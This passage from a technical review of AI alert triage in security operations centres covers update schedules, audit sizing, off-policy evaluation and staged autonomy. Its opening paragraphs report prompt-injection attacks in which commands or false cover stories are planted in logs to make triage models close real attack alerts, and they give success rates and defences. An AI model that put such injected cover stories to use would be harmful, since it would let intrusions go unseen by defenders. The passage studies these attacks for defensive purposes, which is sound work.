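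Models differ widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested models that debug cloud systems, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 83.4% across three production models. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

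Canale tested a more persistent attacker, which saw the model's verdict and tried again. Plausible cover stories worked better than fixed instructions, which rarely succeeded. Within eight tries, the attacker got a small Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have left open. This fell to 30% when the model could close only low-risk alerts with high confidence. For Gemini 4, the rates within four tries were 17% without that restriction and 8% with it.

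Marking log fields as untrusted can't fully solve this problem, because a cover story is false evidence, not an instruction. Independent evidence is a better defence. In Canale's complete pipeline, the attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. It got two alerts closed, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

### Continual updates or periodic retraining

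A system that updates continually can learn about a new attack within hours, but it learns from bad feedback just as quickly. Suppose 16 wrong labels arrive in one day. If the system updates after every 32 labels, the wrong ones could make up half of one update. If it retrains monthly on 3,000 labels, they make up about 0.5% of the data, but the system takes two weeks on average to learn from a new attack.

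Some retraining is clearly better than none. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that malware classifiers did much better with periodic retraining, and that retraining only after drift was detected worked about as well. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) compared several update schedules on security alerts. The table shows its results on 845,380 alerts, of which the dataset labels 16,077 as important. Not all of the important alerts are confirmed attacks.

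| Update method | Important alerts found | Lost | Gained | False positives | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,805 | – | – | 1,400 | 0 |
| When scores shift, labels chosen by score | 6,477 | 2,328 | 3,000 | 3,517 | 2,000 |
| When scores shift, random labels | 11,291 | 1,011 | 6,497 | about 8,360 | 2,000 |
| Every 10,000 alerts, random labels | 7,187 | 835 | 2,217 | about 3,035 | 2,000 |
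| When scores shift, with a check before each update | 5,805 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 3,550 |

"Lost" is the number of important alerts that the original classifier found and the updated one missed. With labels chosen by score, the updated classifier found more important alerts in total but missed 40% of those the original had found. Recall fell from 52% to 47% for detection rules that appeared in the original training data, and rose from 18% to 32% for rules that did not. The classifier may have stopped detecting older patterns because each update used only the newest labels.

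With the same number of labels, periodic updates using random labels found more of the important alerts, lost fewer and raised fewer false positives than the score-based updates. Triggered updates using random labels found the most, but raised six times the original number of false positives. The choice of labels therefore mattered at least as much as the timing of updates.

The check rejected any update that lowered recall or raised false positives on past labelled alerts. It rejected all 71 proposed updates, so the SOC would have collected 3,550 labels without improving the model. On another dataset, it accepted 7 of 15 updates, which cut false positives from 522 to 471 but lost two detections.

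The labels in these tests were always correct and arrived immediately, so the results don't measure the harm from poisoned or late feedback. That harm would strengthen the case for slower updates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a useful intermediate step, which is to warn people when the system detects drift but has too few labels to retrain safely.

For most SOCs, periodic retraining on old and new labels together looks like the safer default. SOCs can still allow fast updates that only add escalations. A SOC that learns of a new attack can immediately send matching alerts to analysts, then wait for the next reviewed retraining before letting the system close more alerts. Bad feedback could then quickly waste analysts' time, but it couldn't hide an attack unless it passed that review.

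### The cost of random investigation

Random investigation makes it harder for an attacker to find alerts that nobody reads. In the earlier example with four groups of alerts, six analysts can examine all the alerts in groups A and B and a random 48 of the 400 in group C. They never look at group D, which has 9,360 alerts and only two real attacks. An attacker who knows this will try to trigger only alerts in group D.

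Suppose the SOC moves 28 of the 48 group C investigations to random alerts in group D. This takes about 4.7 analyst-hours a day. The analysts would miss about one more group C attack every two days, but would find one of the usual group D attacks about every 170 days. An attacker who raises a single alert in group D would have a 0.3% chance of being caught, and one who raises 24 would have a 7% chance.

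*MESA* (2026) found a similarly poor tradeoff when randomizing which communication channels between AI agents to protect. The defender could protect two channels, while the attacker could corrupt three. When the defender always protected the two highest-ranked channels, 9.2% of attacks succeeded if the attacker knew only the ranking, and 58.3% succeeded if the attacker planned around the protection. Choosing channels uniformly at random changed these rates to 14.7% and 55.0%. The second rate fell only slightly because the defender could protect too few channels.

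A SOC can get more from the same analyst time by randomising within a smaller set of alerts. If the 28 investigations cover only the 400 group D alerts from its most important servers, each alert has a 7% chance of being read, and an attack that raises 24 of them has an 82% chance of being caught. An attack that raises only one would still usually get through, and alerts from other machines would go unread unless the SOC secretly changed the set from time to time.

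## Checking a policy before and after it may close alerts

A SOC that leaves some alerts unread needs to know how many real attacks are among them. No single test measures this, so a careful SOC gives a triage policy more authority in stages and learns something different at each stage.

### From historical test to autonomy

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
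| Historical test | The policy judges past alerts that are newer than its training data | Accuracy on alerts with known verdicts | Attacks that analysts missed or never examined |
| Shadow mode | The policy judges live alerts, but nobody sees its verdicts | Missing data, delays, drift, disagreement with analysts | Its effect on analysts, or its errors on alerts nobody examines |
| Recommendation only | Analysts see the verdicts and make every decision | Time saved, reversals | What analysts would have decided unaided |
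| Narrow closure | The policy closes alerts from one familiar rule | The effect on the queue and, with audits, the miss rate for that rule | Errors under other rules |
| Wider closure | The SOC adds rules one at a time | Whether the results hold elsewhere | Errors on attacks that haven't happened yet |

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, which describes new triage features in the company's SIEM, recommends a similar order. Automatic closing is off by default. The paper advises customers to first let the agent add notes and tags to alerts from a few well-understood rules and compare its verdicts with their analysts' decisions. They can then turn on closing one rule at a time, watching missed threats more closely than queue length.

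In the historical test, every training alert should be older than every test alert. Turcotte and colleagues warn that a random split lets a model learn from later attacks, which inflates its score. When they tested AACT on public data, they also made each analyst's label available only after a realistic delay. Otherwise AACT's running counts would have included decisions analysts had not yet made. Thresholds should also be set on data separate from the test data. Canale set them on three simulated periods and scored the pipelines on seven others.

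Shadow mode provides verdicts that the policy can't have influenced, but slowly. In the SOC from the earlier examples, six analysts can examine 288 of 10,000 daily alerts. If they pick at random, they find about 1.4 of the 50 attacks a day and need six weeks to find 60. Even if the policy gets all 60 right, its recall could still be as low as 95%.

The recommendation stage can expose problems that accuracy figures alone don't show. When Elastic added AI summaries to cases in its own SOC, about 40% of the verdicts were wrong. Analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

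Good results with one rule may not carry over to the next, and adding machines alone can make results worse. In Canale's simulation, a tenfold increase in the number of machines halved the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false positives a day.

### Why public datasets are weak stand-ins

Many published systems are tested only on historical data, which often contains no SOC alerts. About two-thirds of the alert-filtering studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues used CICIDS2017 or its 2018 successor, which contain records of network connections. The labels in such datasets usually mark attacks rather than analysts' decisions. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset is much closer to the task, with 1.6 million alerts and triage labels from real organisations. It lacks records of how analysts investigated, details about the organisations, and the six months of coverage that Ndichu and colleagues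 consider necessary for studying drift.

AACT's results show how much easier public data can be. At the same threshold of 0.5, its "malicious" verdicts had 99% precision and 91% recall on the public dataset, compared with 79% and 78% on alerts from Sophos. Turcotte and colleagues explain that the public alerts came from only three traditional detection systems and were less varied. Filters had also removed duplicates and obvious noise from the Sophos alerts, so the easiest cases were gone.

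A simulation can also make a system look better than it is. Canale's simulated company logs everything and links every account to its devices. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lack those links, Canale's pipelines only once found the activity of a team posing as attackers without exceeding the false-positive budget.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

A SOC's own log can answer some questions without a live trial. Off-policy evaluation uses the decisions of an old process to estimate how a new policy would have done. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies each logged result by

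(probability that the new policy takes that action) / (probability that the old process took it)

Suppose a log covers 2,000 alerts, and both the old process and the new policy choose at random within each group.

| | Server alerts | Laptop alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share examined by the old process | 50% | 10% |
| Attacks found | 10 | 4 |
| Share the new policy would examine | 20% | 40% |
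| Weight | 0.4 | 4 |
| Estimated attacks found by the new policy | 4 | 16 |

Both policies examine 600 alerts, and the new one should find about 20 attacks instead of 14. But each laptop attack in the log counts as four. If the old process had happened to find two laptop attacks instead of four, the two policies would have tied at 12.

The estimate also depends on correct weights, which nobody can calculate if analysts choose alerts for reasons the log doesn't record. Analysts rarely pick alerts at random. For investigations with several steps, the weights of the steps are multiplied together. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old process to choose each of four queries, a single logged investigation gets a weight of 256 and can dominate the estimate.

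The method fails for alerts that the old process never examined. Suppose the log also contains 1,000 printer alerts, all closed unread. There are no results to weight, so the estimate adds nothing for examining these alerts, however many attacks they contain. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate is off by exactly the reward expected from the actions the old policy never took. A larger log doesn't help, because it contains no information about those rewards (*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, 2022).

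In triage, this error tends to favour the more dangerous policy. When the reward consists of penalties, an unobserved result counts as 0, the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which a good policy scores −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Even with an unlimited log, training can select the bad policy if at least 60% of its actions are ones the old policy never took. A triage policy that closes every printer alert would look free of misses for the same reason.

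Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding actions the old policy never took, filling in estimated rewards for them, and allowing only policies that seldom take them. Restricting the choice of policies worked particularly well in their experiments. Forbidding the actions could backfire in a SOC, because the old process never examined a printer alert and the rule would prevent the new policy from ever examining one. A safer rule is to let a policy close only the kinds of alert that analysts have sometimes examined.

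If the old process used a fixed cut-off, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* offers a partial solution by comparing cases close to the cut-off. A SOC that examined every alert scored 7 or higher could learn something about alerts scored just below 7, but nothing about those scored 2.

An estimate can be steady and still be wrong. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a log covers only actions the new policy would never take, the estimate is always zero, and therefore useless. The reliable remedy is for analysts to review a random share of every kind of alert, including those the policy would close.

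### How many closed alerts to audit

If a share m of closed alerts are real attacks, the chance that a random sample of n closed alerts contains none is (1 − m)ⁿ. When an audit finds no attacks in the sample, setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate among closed alerts, which is about 3/n.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, analysts have to audit about 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes per alert. In a SOC with 9,500 closures a day, a miss rate of 0.1% still means 9 or 10 missed attacks daily. If the policy catches 45 attacks a day, its recall could be as low as 83%.

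The triage system in the earlier examples misses five attacks a day among 9,457 closures, a rate of 0.053%. An audit of 3,000 closures would find at least one of these attacks about 80% of the time. If it finds one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, which allows for up to 15 missed attacks a day. To show that the system misses at most one attack a day, analysts would have to read about 28,500 closed alerts, about three days' worth, and find no missed attacks.

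These figures also hold only if auditors recognise every attack. If they recognise only 80%, a clean audit of 3,000 is consistent with up to 12 missed attacks a day instead of 9 or 10.

The number of audits depends on the miss rate the SOC wants to rule out, not on the number of closures. This is a strong reason to start with a narrow class of alerts. For a rule with 300 closures a day, the same 3,000 clean audits rule out more than about one missed attack every three days. But 30 such rules would need 90,000 audits if each had to meet the bound separately.

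Most SOCs would have to spread the audits out. Forty audits take most of one analyst's shift, so 3,000 would take 75 days at 40 a day. The alerts may have changed by then, and if the SOC retrains the policy before the audits are finished, the earlier ones will have tested the old version.

### Audits by risk, and planted attacks

Random audits are the only kind that gives every closed alert the same chance of being reviewed, but they find few missed attacks. With five missed attacks among 9,457 closures, 40 random audits a day would find one about every 47 days.

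Suppose four of those five attacks are among the 500 closures the policy was least sure about. If analysts do all 40 audits in that group, they find an attack about every three days, and the SOC can learn something to fix from each one. But they never look at the other 8,957 closures, so they can't find the fifth attack or any others like it.

A SOC can combine the two, for example with 30 audits in the risky group and 10 among the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, it then has to weight each group's miss rate by the group's size. AACT's audit sample needs the same correction because it gives every alert type an equal share. Suppose analysts audit 100 closures of a common type and find no attacks, then audit 100 of a rare type and find four. The raw miss rate is 2%. If the common type has 9,000 closures a day and the rare one 500, the estimated rate is 0.2%, or 20 attacks a day,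 all of the rare type. There could still be up to 270 more a day among the common type, even though the audit found none.

Because real attacks are rare, security staff plant harmless imitations or replay recorded attacks, and check whether the resulting alerts reach an analyst. If the policy escalates all of 60 planted attacks, its recall on attacks like these is probably at least 95%. Sixty such tests are more informative about recall than 3,000 random audits, and they don't depend on an auditor recognising an attack.

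However, the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Canale's pipeline detected far fewer attacks of new types than of familiar ones, so a SOC that planted only familiar attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection. The planted attacks should include new techniques, and their alerts should carry no marker that the policy could learn. Planted attacks don't measure how many real attacks are among the closed alerts, so a SOC also needs random audits.

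### Figures that belong together

No single number can justify letting a policy close alerts, because each one can look good while another is terrible. A useful report contains at least:

- recall for each severity level and attack type
- the benign precision of closures, with the share of attacks in the alert stream
- the number of alerts sent to analysts and the hours spent on them
- time to verdict and time to containment
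- calibration
- reversals by analysts, in each direction

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident-response agents, illustrates why results should be broken down by type. Its agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The figures were 99.3% and 61.0% for password-guessing attacks, and 94.0% and 82.7% for misconfigurations. The agent therefore missed 6% of real misconfigurations but only 0.7% of real password-guessing attacks, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure.

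Benign precision depends on how common attacks are. CrowdStrike's analysts would accept automatic closure at 98% benign precision. In a SOC where 0.5% of alerts are real attacks, a program that closes every alert reaches 99.5%. In CrowdStrike's test week, when about 61% of alerts were malicious, the same program would have scored about 39%. A SOC that adopts the 98% target without checking its own share of attacks could approve a policy that detects nothing.

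Workload is just as misleading on its own. Tsegai and colleagues tested five standard methods. The one that sent analysts the fewest alerts (8.5%) investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote, but it dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

Recall also depends on whether it is counted by alert or by attack. Canale distinguishes a closed attack alert from a lost attack, which has no open alert left. If an attack raises five alerts and the policy closes four, recall by alert is 20%, but an analyst can still find the attack. Recall by attack is closer to what a SOC cares about, while recall by alert gives earlier warning that the policy is closing the wrong alerts.

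To check calibration, the SOC groups closures by confidence and compares each group with the audit results. It has to repeat this regularly, because a threshold can stop working within a week, as Khanna and colleagues found.

Recording when analysts reverse the AI's verdict takes little effort. Elastic's case system stores the AI's verdict and confidence next to the closure reason that the analyst must choose, and analysts can tick a box to mark the AI as wrong and explain why. Cases where the AI labeled an alert benign and the analyst disagreed are the most valuable, because they would have been misses under automatic closing. Once automatic closing begins, analysts no longer see the alerts that the AI closes, so reversals may drop only because analysts are reviewing fewer alerts.

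### How much autonomy deployed systems have

AACT at Sophos is the best-documented case of autonomous alert closure. It closed 61% of alerts without human approval. Turcotte and colleagues report fewer than one wrong closure per customer per week. They also report that analysts notified customers noticeably faster, but give no figure. AACT is a supervised classifier, so its success supports automatic closure but not reinforcement learning.

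Elastic gives the AI less authority in its own SOC. Three language-model agents study past cases, investigate the alert and write a summary. An analyst then closes the case, often with one click. The AI's verdict now matches the analyst's closure reason in 92% of cases, up from 60%. Elastic kept the same model and gave the agents more context, including instructions for each detection rule and the analysts' closure reasons from the past 30 days.

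The improvement is probably real, since analysts went from ignoring the summaries to using them, but 92% agreement doesn't establish 92% accuracy. Analysts see the AI's verdict before they choose a reason, and the quickest button confirms that verdict. The agents also read how analysts closed earlier cases under the same rule, so they can match analysts by repeating past decisions. Elastic gives a rule with 48 false positives in 50 cases as an example of useful history. A program that always answered "false positive" would be right on 96% of those cases and miss the other two.

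Other vendors provide less evidence. Google Cloud announced a public preview of an agent that plans an investigation, runs searches and decides whether an alert is a true or false positive. In a Stellar Cyber press release, the chief executive of M-Theory Group, a customer, credits Stellar Cyber's automatic triage with closing 64% of false positives and saving each analyst a full day of work. Judging whether that was a good trade would also require the number of real attacks the triage closed.

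In the university SOC study, Banstola and colleagues reviewed every report their agent wrote and say it cut triage time by about 40%. On the first attempt at each ticket, the agent cut the average time from about 16 minutes to 10, a saving of 37%. This is consistent with their estimate, but the 37% figure comes from four tickets per method, all handled by the people who built the agent.

Triage research assumes far more autonomy than most triage systems have. Ndichu and colleagues classify 55 of their 87 core studies as automation without analyst feedback during use. Only 9 of the 87 have evidence from real SOC data or operations. Only one was tested in more than one environment.

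### The dispute over automatic closure

Supporters of automatic closure argue that if a machine doesn't judge an alert, often nobody will. Without a triage system, the six analysts in the running example examine 288 alerts chosen at random each day and find one or two attacks. With the system they find about 24, although it also closes five attacks that nobody will see. Turcotte and colleagues add that analysts make more labelling mistakes as alerts pile up, which is one reason experts at Sophos considered AACT's error rate acceptable.

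Khanna and colleagues estimate that an analyst spends about an hour on each detection, which would make the shortage even worse, but most detections in their test week probably took much less time. Analysts labelled all 42,686 of them, which at an hour each would have occupied more than 1,000 full-time analysts.

Most of this argument supports ranking alerts rather than closing them. If the system put the same 543 alerts at the top of the queue and left the rest open, the analysts would find just as many attacks. Other tools may also ignore an alert once it is closed. In Elastic's product, for example, customers can have the triage agent close likely false positives before a second tool searches the open alerts for connected attacks. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, the second tool could miss the connection. But a queue that grows by more than 9,000 alerts a day is of little use, and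 someone will eventually clear it in bulk.

One reason to keep a person involved in every closure is that a wrong closure may never come to light, whereas an analyst will notice a wrong escalation. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, and note that analysts contribute accountability, knowledge of context and the ability to recognise new kinds of threat.

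Those strengths take time to apply. Reviewing a day's 9,457 closures at ten minutes each would take 1,576 hours. Elastic instructs its summarising agent to write for an analyst "who has 5 seconds". At five seconds each, the reviews would take 13 hours, but an analyst could only judge whether each summary sounds plausible, not check the evidence.

The same 13 hours would be enough for 79 proper audits. If analysts did those audits among the 500 riskiest closures, they would find about 0.63 missed attacks a day, out of five. Five-second approvals would have to catch more than one wrong closure in eight to do better. A SOC can measure its analysts' catch rate by planting attacks among the closures and counting how many they stop. If they stop fewer than one in eight, having a person approve every closure is more a formality than a safeguard.

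A SOC with only a few hundred closures a day can properly review each one and has little reason to stop. Larger SOCs can at least make closures reversible by keeping closed alerts searchable and reopening them when analysts confirm an attack on the same machine or account. At Sophos, nearly all the security events behind wrongly closed alerts also raised alerts that AACT handled correctly, so reopening could recover most of the lost evidence. Reopening would not help with an attack that raises only one alert.
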